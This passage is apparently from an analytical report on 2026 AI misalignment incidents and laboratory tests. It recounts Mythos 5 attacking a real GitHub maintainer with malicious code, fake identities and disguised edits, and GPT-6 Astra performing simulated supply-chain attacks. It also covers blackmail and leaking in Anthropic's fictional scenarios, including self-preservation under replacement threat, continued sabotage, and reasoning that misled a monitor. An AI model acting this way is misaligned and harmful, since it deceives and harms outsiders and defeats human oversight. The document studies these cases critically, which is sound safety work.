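Some definitions of misalignment don't require a system to know that it is exceeding its limits. All four models used means that their developers did not intend, and nobody directed them to attack outsiders, so the cases are autonomous misalignment in that sense. They also involved operator error, and Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

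### Limits of the finding and outside checks

Anthropic's second verdict is harsher than its first but falls far short of concluding that the models turned against people. Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond solving their exercises, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal evidence of what they had done. A search of some 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad. The models kept working towards the flag even after obtaining a stranger's passwords and user records, which a thief would have used for other purposes. However, the finding about concealment does not establish that everything Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings was candid.

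Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the chain of thought, but few people have the access needed to examine the model's internal activity. In September, Anthropic announced that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, would investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

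A METR review from 20 October is separate from that investigation, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. They worked only from that report, under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact passages. Anthropic redacted nothing, but reviewing a company's report does not replace reading the transcripts independently.

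## Sorting an event with several causes: the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests

Anthropic's four incidents each involved both a badly configured test and a Claude model that went beyond its task. Anthropic could compare its models only afterwards, in simulations, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed. The causes of a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are easier to separate, because UK AISI had put seven models through the same exercise and counted the runs.

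### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The exercise was a capture-the-flag task set on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

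In the most serious run, described in Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried the exercise's intended routes and failed. It noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, and wrongly concluded that an unrelated project there was part of the system it was supposed to break into. It then submitted a code change containing malicious code to that project. When the project's maintainer refused the change, the agent opened accounts under invented names and used them to vouch for the code. It had also researched the maintainers. When somebody publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused again, and the session ran out of time.

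Agents also sent messages and files to strangers to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert human prevented harm.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no agent escaped from its sandbox. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so counting them as 19 separate attacks would exaggerate what happened.

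### What people contributed

Nobody at UK AISI wanted a stranger's project to suffer. They had asked for an attack, but on their own simulated network, so this was not misuse. They did, however, make the incident possible in several ways:

- They left the internet connection open, partly so that agents could download tools and partly to match what a capable human attacker could do.
- They switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the safeguards that normally block hacking, in order to measure what the models could do at their best.
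- In some runs the task prompt contained an error, which led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of scope.
- They did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. Until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed telling.
- They had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. A general security alert exposed the incident on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

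The agent's contribution was to choose the victim, deceive him and disguise what it had done. Nobody had suggested any of this.

### Taking the causes away one at a time

Weighing a cause means asking whether, without it, the harm would have been impossible, rarer or unchanged.

No agent could have reached the maintainer without the internet connection. But the connection was open in all 122 runs, and 112 of them had no unsanctioned action. The open connection therefore explains how an attack on outsiders was possible, but not why only some runs went wrong. The same is true of the missing classifiers. They would probably have stopped the attack on the maintainer, but they would also have stopped much of the assigned hacking.

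Only some of the runs had the faulty prompt. UK AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. Lemieux and Abouzeid connect this to the sociologist Robert Merton's theory that people under pressure to reach a goal tend to invent their own routes when the legitimate one is blocked. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, so the error may have made misbehaviour more common but wasn't necessary for it.

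Changing the model made a large difference. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. If the choice of model were irrelevant, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions would be about 1 in 3,000. The set-up alone therefore does not explain the incident.

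That figure treats the runs as independent, but they were not entirely independent, because some agents picked up accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. If one bad run helped to cause others, the odds are less extreme. The comparison would also be unfair if Mythos 5 had received more than its share of faulty prompts.

The clean record of the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks. If their 44 runs were divided evenly, each model had about nine. A model as prone to misbehave as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time. A less capable model may also avoid incidents only because it can't work out how to attack an outsider, or gets stuck when it tries.

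### Re-running the attack

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up analyses, rather than the joint review Kumari describes. The two groups shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement on a point is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent analyses.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) could remove causes that had been mixed together in July. When an agent's transcript gets too long, software condenses the earlier part into notes called a compaction summary, and the agent continues from those. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They added up to 16 corrections indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real, then let the model continue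 with simulated tools.

With all 16 corrections in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 re-runs, counting cases where it prepared another attempt. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four corrections were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. So the attack does not depend on the model lacking information about its victim.

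A plain prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 re-runs. This suggests that the lack of an explicit ban was an important cause, and UK AISI could easily have included one. But a model that ignores an explicit ban 12% of the time is not safe to leave unsupervised with an internet connection. Operators usually put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might have more effect than it did among notes that partly contradicted it.

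Anthropic's replays suggest that when the model is warned also matters. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in 13% when researchers had first edited its notes to warn that it might harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this momentum and says the model's progress notes made its plan look already settled. Anthropic found no sign that the model had any goal except solving the exercise, but described the fake identities as a severe form of dishonesty that the company had never seen in its own tests.

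Järviniemi and colleagues also gave Mythos 5's notes to other models. Across ten models, including Mythos 5, 42% of re-runs continued the attack, and in the main comparison only Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The situation therefore explains some of the behaviour, since most models sometimes continued an attack they found half finished in notes presented as their own, but this does not show that they would have started one. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the point where the attack began, Mythos 5 started it in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%.

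### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 arguments for this claim that they considered plainly invalid. The most common, found in 90% of the model's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The model took the file as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, but many human programmers keep one. Another, circular argument was that the organisers must control the victim, because the exercise must have a solution and this attack was the only route left.

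Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers treat this one-sidedness as evidence of motivated reasoning, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. But some one-sidedness would occur even without motivated reasoning. The maintainer was real, so most arguments that he was simulated had to be bad, while there was good evidence that he was real. A fairer test would include some simulated maintainers and check whether the model argued badly in both directions. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

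### Were the other models more restrained or less able?

The same researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how common the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts but left the model to come up with the idea of attacking an outsider. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and recorded the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
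|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reported that it couldn't see a workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. The five clean models in July raised the same doubt, which turns out to be justified for at least one model. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for its transcript in 153 of 200 runs.

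GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave better if it believed the victims were real. But the attacks were still outside its assigned scope, and a model that attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake will be dangerous when it is wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was.

### Why the newer Claude models did better

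Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 hardly ever attacked, and the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. UK AISI's researchers would not attribute the change to training, because the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test may not behave well when it doesn't.

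This suspicion is different from Astra's. A model may behave worse than it would in reality if it thinks its victims are fake, but better if it thinks researchers are checking its conduct.

A rough calculation suggests that awareness is not the whole explanation. Mythos 5.1 attacked once in 300 runs. If it never attacks when it suspects an alignment test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, then it must have suspected a test, openly or silently, in more than 99% of the 300 runs. That is possible but seems unlikely. In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts, according to figures collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The audits used other scenarios, so the 35% may not carry over.

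Training probably accounts for some of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much. The share was 43% for the later Mythos 5.2, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by varying how realistic the same scenario looks and checking whether the attack rate rises as the model becomes less suspicious.

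### When human and machine aims mix

By the definitions used so far, the July incident was autonomous misalignment that operator error made possible. Some critics would say the labels are poor because the incident needs two of them.

Katja Grace, whose definitions sort outcomes by who wanted them, raised this problem herself. She imagines a man called Bob who is considering an AI system that plans business strategy and would determine whether his company thrives or struggles. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. Eventually the systems put all the resources of the universe into making businesses thrive, and the future is otherwise worthless. This sounds like misalignment, because the values that won were the machines' own, but it also sounds to Grace like misuse, because people like Bob knowingly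 chose it. Legislators or the technology's makers may also have let Bob make that choice by accident.

Her example is a good argument against giving each outcome a single label, but a weaker one against the labels themselves, because they can instead describe what each cause contributed. Bob made a choice, the systems had aims their makers did not intend, and the legislators overlooked something. These can all be true, and each needs its own remedy.

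Grace is also right that nobody can divide such an outcome into shares. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of the attacks on outsiders in July. Using any of the other six models in place of Mythos 5 would probably have prevented most of them. Counted as shares, these add up to well over 100%, so a reporter who asks what percentage of the incident was the AI's fault can't get a correct answer.

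### Recklessness, and whether "accident" hides it

Bob accepts the ruined future but doesn't want it, so he isn't quite a misuser as this reference defines the word. He isn't simply mistaken either. David Krueger's complaint that the word "accident" can hide recklessness applies here, since reckless people know that something could go badly wrong and carry on.

UK AISI's part in the July incident shows why the complaint matters. Its staff knew that open internet access was a risk but had judged it acceptable with earlier models, and they concede that they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. They also had some warning. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a post from 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, that reported cheating in all of UK AISI's cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, which UK AISI maintains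 it did not anticipate. On this evidence its conduct looks closer to negligence than to recklessness, but a reader who saw only the word "accident" would not know that there was any conduct to judge.

Steven Byrnes replies that people get blamed for accidents all the time. He is right about the word, but some readers will still take "accident" as an excuse. It helps to ask instead whether anybody intended the harm, and then, separately, how much the people in charge knew and what precautions they took. An answer such as "nobody intended it, and they had been warned" avoids the misunderstanding.

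### Dropping the split between misuse and misalignment

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. His proposal has some merit for planning defences, because the network controls that UK AISI is now building would stop an agent that obeys a thief as well as one that disobeys its instructions. It would also be difficult to tell who was using whom if a small group seized power with the help of AI systems that had aims of their own, and the answer would make little difference to most of the victims.

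The distinction still matters after an incident, because some important remedies work for only one kind of case. Anthropic could respond to the GTG-1002 spies by banning their accounts. In the Mythos 5 case, there was no such user to ban, and the model would have had the same tendencies in its next task. Investigators need to know which kind of case they have to decide whether to look for a culprit or retrain the model. It therefore seems reasonable to ignore the distinction when building barriers but keep it when explaining incidents.

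### Pressures that no single person controls

Zwetsloot and Dafoe have a different objection to the older division into misuse and accident, which is that both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused a system or the part that failed. They take a structural perspective and ask what made that step likely. In the Uber crash, for example, the last step was the engineers' decision to switch off a brake, but competition with other companies had given them a reason to do it.

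UK AISI's decisions to allow open internet access and disable classifiers were also common practice in tests of advanced models, because evaluators want to know the most a model can do. Järviniemi and colleagues list incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in which agents reached real targets too. More cautious staff at UK AISI might have prevented its own incident, but most of the others would still have happened.

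Closing one connection would have prevented the July incident, so it was not structural in Shah and colleagues' sense. The series of incidents comes much closer to being structural. A single event and the pattern it belongs to can have different explanations, and when people argue about whether industry pressure was to blame for an incident, often one side means the event and the other means the pattern.

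Structural explanations can fail to show what anyone could do differently. Lemieux and Abouzeid avoid this by borrowing from criminology three roles for people who might have intervened. The handler restrains the offender, the guardian looks after the target, and the place manager is responsible for the surroundings. In their account of the July tests, UK AISI had deliberately weakened the handler's role. The guardians were the maintainer and the member of the public who opened suspicious code in an isolated environment, and both fulfilled their role. UK AISI was also the place manager, and it had left the setting open.

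Better monitoring would have helped the handler. Anthropic told reporters that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true, but Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's monitors in the PyPI incident.

### Rating who acted separately from why

People arguing about these incidents often confuse whether an agent carried out an attack with why it did. An investigator can be sure of the first and unsure of the second, so Lemieux and Abouzeid propose rating the evidence for each separately. Their first rating, actor attribution, is confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions. The second is confidence in the stated cause, which can be high only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. They also record where the event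 happened, such as in a deployed product or a test, and how independent the source is.

They rate UK AISI's case high for who acted and medium for why. UK AISI had the transcripts of the runs, and GitHub confirmed that the agents' activity had broken its terms of service. In August, UK AISI reported "a mixed picture" on the cause. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, UK AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

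Anthropic's four incidents show why it helps to have separate ratings for who acted and why. Between July and September, Anthropic withdrew much of its explanation, but nobody had reason to doubt that its models had carried out the attacks. A single rating for the whole story would have made the withdrawal look like a reason to doubt the models' role too. The two ratings differ even more for an OpenAI model that used a leaked password-like key during training and then invented data, where the rating is high for who acted and low for why.

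The first rating, however, combines whether an AI agent acted with whether a person directed it, and an investigator should rate these separately. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate the attack on the matplotlib maintainer low for who acted, because the agent's anonymous operator came forward later. But Shambaugh had good evidence that an AI agent wrote the post. It remained doubtful whether the operator had ordered it.

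The ratings also have to change as evidence arrives. Lemieux and Abouzeid collected their cases up to the end of September, before the October re-runs supplied the kind of controlled comparison they ask for. The re-runs give good grounds for saying that a lack of information about the victim does not fully explain Mythos 5's attack, and that an explicit ban would have prevented most of the continued attacks. They do not establish why the model behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded reasoning that led to finished tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound, but they had no access to the details of that training and call their evidence indirect. A medium rating for the cause still seems right. A careful account of the incident would state as fact that an AI agent tried to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code, and would describe any explanation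 of why it did so as only probable.

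## Reading laboratory tests in which models choose to harm people

In July 2026 Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real maintainer, but in most behavioural tests the victim is invented. Researchers write a situation, put a model in it many times, and count how often it does something harmful. The count shows that the model will do this under the stated conditions, but not that it has done it to a real person or how often it would in ordinary use.

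A company learns something similar when it sends its staff a fake phishing email, a message designed to trick people into giving up a password. If the security team rewords the email until half the staff click, it learns that such an email works on them. No passwords have been stolen, and the team still doesn't know how many equally convincing real phishing emails will arrive.

For any one kind of situation, the expected amount of harm is a product of three numbers:

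harmful acts = jobs done × share of jobs in which the situation arises × rate of harm when it arises

A test estimates only how often a model harms somebody when a situation arises, not how often the situation arises in real use. Suppose a model harms somebody in 96% of runs of a scenario, and agents built on it do 10 million jobs a day. With that same test result, there will be nearly ten cases a day if the situation arises in one job in a million, but only about one every hundred days if it arises in one in a billion.

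### The invented company

The best-known test of this kind is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, released in June 2025. Researchers had 16 models from several developers play "Alex", an agent that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. In the blackmail scenario, Alex learns from the emails that the company will replace it later that day and that Kyle, the new executive, is having an affair.

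The researchers varied two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. In one conflict, for example, the instructions told Alex to serve American interests while the company was moving towards a "global perspective". In a second scenario, Alex could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a supposed rival that shared its goal. The table gives the results for eight of the models, from 100 runs per condition.

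| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

In the control condition, which had neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick. This is good evidence that the pressures caused the behaviour. A ban on using personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and a ban on disclosing confidential information reduced its leak rate from 96% to 75%. By the definitions used so far, a model that blackmails someone against a direct order is misaligned, even if the victim is fictional.

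The scenario was also highly artificial, as Anthropic explains. In it, staff had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers added these details to make blackmail look like the only option left. They also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of their own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave.

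Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate therefore partly reflects how hard the researchers worked to find its weak points. The table also isn't a fair ranking, because nobody put the same effort into testing the other companies' models. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from zero to 12%.

### How a scenario became a headline

The story first spread from a passage in the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's document describing its tests of the new models. Willison, who remarked on how much media attention it got, quotes the key sentence: "In these scenarios, Claude Opus 4 will often attempt to blackmail the engineer". Without the words "In these scenarios", the sentence describes an AI that often tries to blackmail engineers. "The engineer" also sounds like a member of Anthropic's staff, but he was a character in made-up emails.

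Coverage of the June study had similar problems. A VentureBeat headline gave an "up to 96% blackmail rate against executives", which reads like a statistic about executives, though the scenario involved only one, who was fictional. The article gave a range of 65% to 96% for leading models, which covers eleven of the sixteen models and omits the five with lower rates. Fortune (2025) wrote that models sometimes chose to blackmail users, which suggests ordinary customers, though it also said clearly that the scenarios were fictional and reported Anthropic's caveat about limited choices.

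Some of what reporters wrote came from Anthropic itself, which said that Opus 4 had "blackmailed the user" and that models "independently and intentionally" chose harm. But Anthropic also said that it knew of no such case in real use, and that its results did not suggest models tend to blackmail people spontaneously. A fair headline would have been something like "Most AI models blackmail fictional executive in test that left them no harmless way to succeed".

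In an even more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the ten models in the published results cancelled it at least half the time. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived" and used it to test whether the models had any limit they would not cross under pressure. People who cite it as evidence that AI has tried to kill people make the same mistake as those who repeated the drone story.

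### Whether the model took the scenario for real

If Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle because it recognised the scenario as fiction, the result would be less worrying. Anthropic tested this by instructing the model to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, Opus 4 called the situation real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real (about 59 of 107) and 6.5% of those it called a test (about 21 of 324).

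Anthropic suggests that its tests may therefore underestimate what models would do in real situations. That may be right, but the comparison is weaker than a proper experiment because the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into. Whatever led it to write "this is real" in one run may also have led it towards blackmail. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's stated view of its situation may not drive its behaviour. Its later work on Mythos 5 gives further reason for caution, because researchers changed what the model wrote about its surroundings without much changing what it did.

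The added instruction also seems to have made Opus 4 blackmail much less often overall. Even if the model had blackmailed in every run where it gave no verdict, its total rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the instruction. Because a few lines of text can cut the blackmail rate by more than half, that rate is a poor guide to how the model would behave in other settings.

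### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares tests like these to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Much of the excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

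Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, see similar weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They argue that much of it relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses language that assumes models have beliefs and intentions. They don't claim that every paper has all these faults, or that scheming is impossible.

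The blackmail study had a control, so the complaint about controls has little force against it. The complaint about theory is stronger. Many of these tests give a model two conflicting goals, and it sometimes follows the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Nobody would fear for humanity if the model wavered between them, yet they consider this formally equivalent to many of the published findings. If they are right, those findings seem menacing because of the cover story used in the test.

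Anthropic's figures fit this account for some models but not others. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs when it had an assigned goal and in none when it faced only the threat of replacement, which looks like excessive loyalty to an instruction. But Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs without any assigned goal, even though the emails said its replacement had the same priorities and it had no second instruction to weigh. Anthropic could not tell whether the cause was something like self-preservation, bad reasoning about what the company needed, or distrust of the story, and suspected a combination.

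Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. Anthropic concedes part of this point. Its prompts put the affair and the shutdown close together, so the models may have used the affair because a detail like that usually matters later in a story. If so, the test is weak evidence of how they would handle an ordinary inbox. But an agent with a working email account would send a real threat, even if it was best described as playing a part.

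Their paper also distinguishes capability, whether a model can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to do it without being told to. They regard a capable model with no harmful propensity as a lesser risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reasonable, but the 37% of runs in which Opus 4 ignored the ban are hard to explain by capability alone. The model had some propensity to blackmail, at least under those conditions.

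### The charge that researchers find what they look for

Mueller, whose article on the matplotlib case also attacked laboratory tests, thinks researchers' incentives are part of the problem. Writing for the Internet Governance Project, he compares the researchers to doctoral students who must find a significant correlation or have wasted their time. He argues that they get funding and press coverage for finding danger, but not for finding scaled-up computing infrastructure. He grants that looking only for positive evidence is partly justified, because "you can't prove a negative". But he complains that nobody measures the limits of AI autonomy, and that researchers' instructions, once disclosed, often contain conflicting objectives.

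These incentives are a good reason to check the work. Anthropic made that easier by releasing its code, and most of the reasons given above for distrusting the 96% figure come from its own write-up. These disclosures narrow the finding but don't refute it. None of the prompts told a model to blackmail anybody, and some models resorted to blackmail even after being told not to.

Another, more general reply to Mueller is that a test built to provoke a failure is still evidence that the failure exists. When security researchers find a flaw in a program, the flaw is real even though they were looking for it. If a developer claims that its safety training reliably prevents blackmail, one well-documented scenario in which its model blackmails someone refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario is. Supporting the claim that models often blackmail people would take much more evidence.

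Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases but argue that one odd act may be random. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and only a pattern of such calls can show which. This is a good argument against relying on a single transcript. Ninety-six blackmails in 100 runs can't be dismissed as chance, but all 100 runs used one carefully tuned prompt, so the pattern may not hold for prompts that differ much from it.

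### Tests that found no sabotage

Mueller's complaint that nobody looks for the limits was too sweeping. In November 2025, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* had reported tests of three Claude models acting as research assistants inside an AI company. The tests checked whether the models would sabotage safety research, for instance by putting subtle bugs into tools for overseeing AI. None did, although two often openly refused certain tasks.

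UK AISI extended this work in April 2026. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 using 297 scenarios. In some of these, the research would threaten the continued operation of the model doing it. Nobody prompted the models to sabotage anything, and UK AISI found no case in which they did.

This result counts against the idea that a threat to a model's existence is enough to make it act against its developers. But if each scenario were one independent trial, a model with a true sabotage rate of 1% would show no sabotage about 5% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence against rates much above 1% in situations like these, though an AI company that ran thousands of such tasks a day would still have reason to worry about lower rates.

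The researchers then ran a harder version of the test. A separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including reasoning and actions, and the researchers gave this to the tested model as its own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued from a history that contained reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning didn't match what it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI doesn't know why.

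A model that continues sabotage someone else started gives weaker evidence of its inclinations than a model that starts sabotage itself. The situation could still arise in practice, because one model may take over a task from another. UK AISI suspects that models which continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in untested circumstances, but says the relationship is unclear.

A good result in these tests is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in other kinds of work. Opus 4.7, the only one of the four that never continued sabotage, broke into a real company's systems during one of Anthropic's hacking exercises.

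The tested models might also have behaved well because they recognised a test. UK AISI had worked on this problem for the November study by running real programming tasks through its simulated environment, and the models couldn't reliably tell those runs from genuine use. The scenarios were less convincing than the environment, because when asked, the models in both studies could still distinguish the sabotage tests from real work. They may not have thought about this unprompted, but it's possible that they behaved well in some cases because they knew they were being tested.

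### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published a post titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains in its second paragraph that everything happened in a simulation, but its title doesn't mention this, and most people who see a link never reach the second paragraph.

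UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model started with a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. It then proposed attacking targets outside the evaluation, invented identities to win the trust of a simulated reviewer, and justified this by claiming the attack was harmless or not forbidden.

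Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures reflect both willingness and skill, because failed attempts aren't counted. They are close to the rates of attempted attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues published in October. GPT-5.5's zero may again be due more to a lack of skill than to unwillingness.

The headline's phrase "despite being told not to" can also mislead. UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still carried out complete attacks after that, but only "occasionally", according to Help Net Security. The 29.2% figure appears to come from runs with the original wording, so a reader who combines it with the headline will think that Astra defied an explicit limit in nearly a third of runs.

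Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employee who got that answer from a manager might also feel entitled to go ahead, but would be unlikely to feel that way about a plan to deceive strangers. It would help to know what Astra does when the reply is "no".

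OpenAI's system card, by contrast, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but both results can be correct, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a hacking task. A claim that one model is "better aligned" than another therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of task.

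UK AISI rightly concludes only that it is "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The main limitation it names is that the model may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block these attacks.

### Questions to ask of any test

1. What did the researchers tell the model? When Anthropic gave Opus 4 different goals in the blueprint scenario, it leaked documents in 84% of runs with a goal about individual autonomy and in 2% with one that put ethical principles first. It also matters who had the idea. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

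2. Did a harmless route exist? If the only alternative to harm is failure, the test measures whether the model will accept failure. Anthropic reports that its models preferred ethical routes when they had them, so its blackmail rates don't apply to those cases. Open refusal and giving up should count as harmless routes, and the model should have some way of knowing that they are available.

3. How many scenarios did the researchers try before this one? Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time whatever the wording, and researchers try 50 wordings with 100 runs each. By luck alone, the worst wording will usually show a rate of 10% or more. Running that wording again on fresh samples would expose the luck. It would not show how the model behaves under the other 49 wordings, so researchers should report those results too.

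4. What did the control condition show? In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as hacking, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. As Summerfield and colleagues object, it might just have played badly. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as bad play. For the odd moves, a useful control would be to have the same models play an opponent they could beat honestly, and count how often they made such moves anyway.

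## The Hugging Face intrusion: how one event was exaggerated and played down

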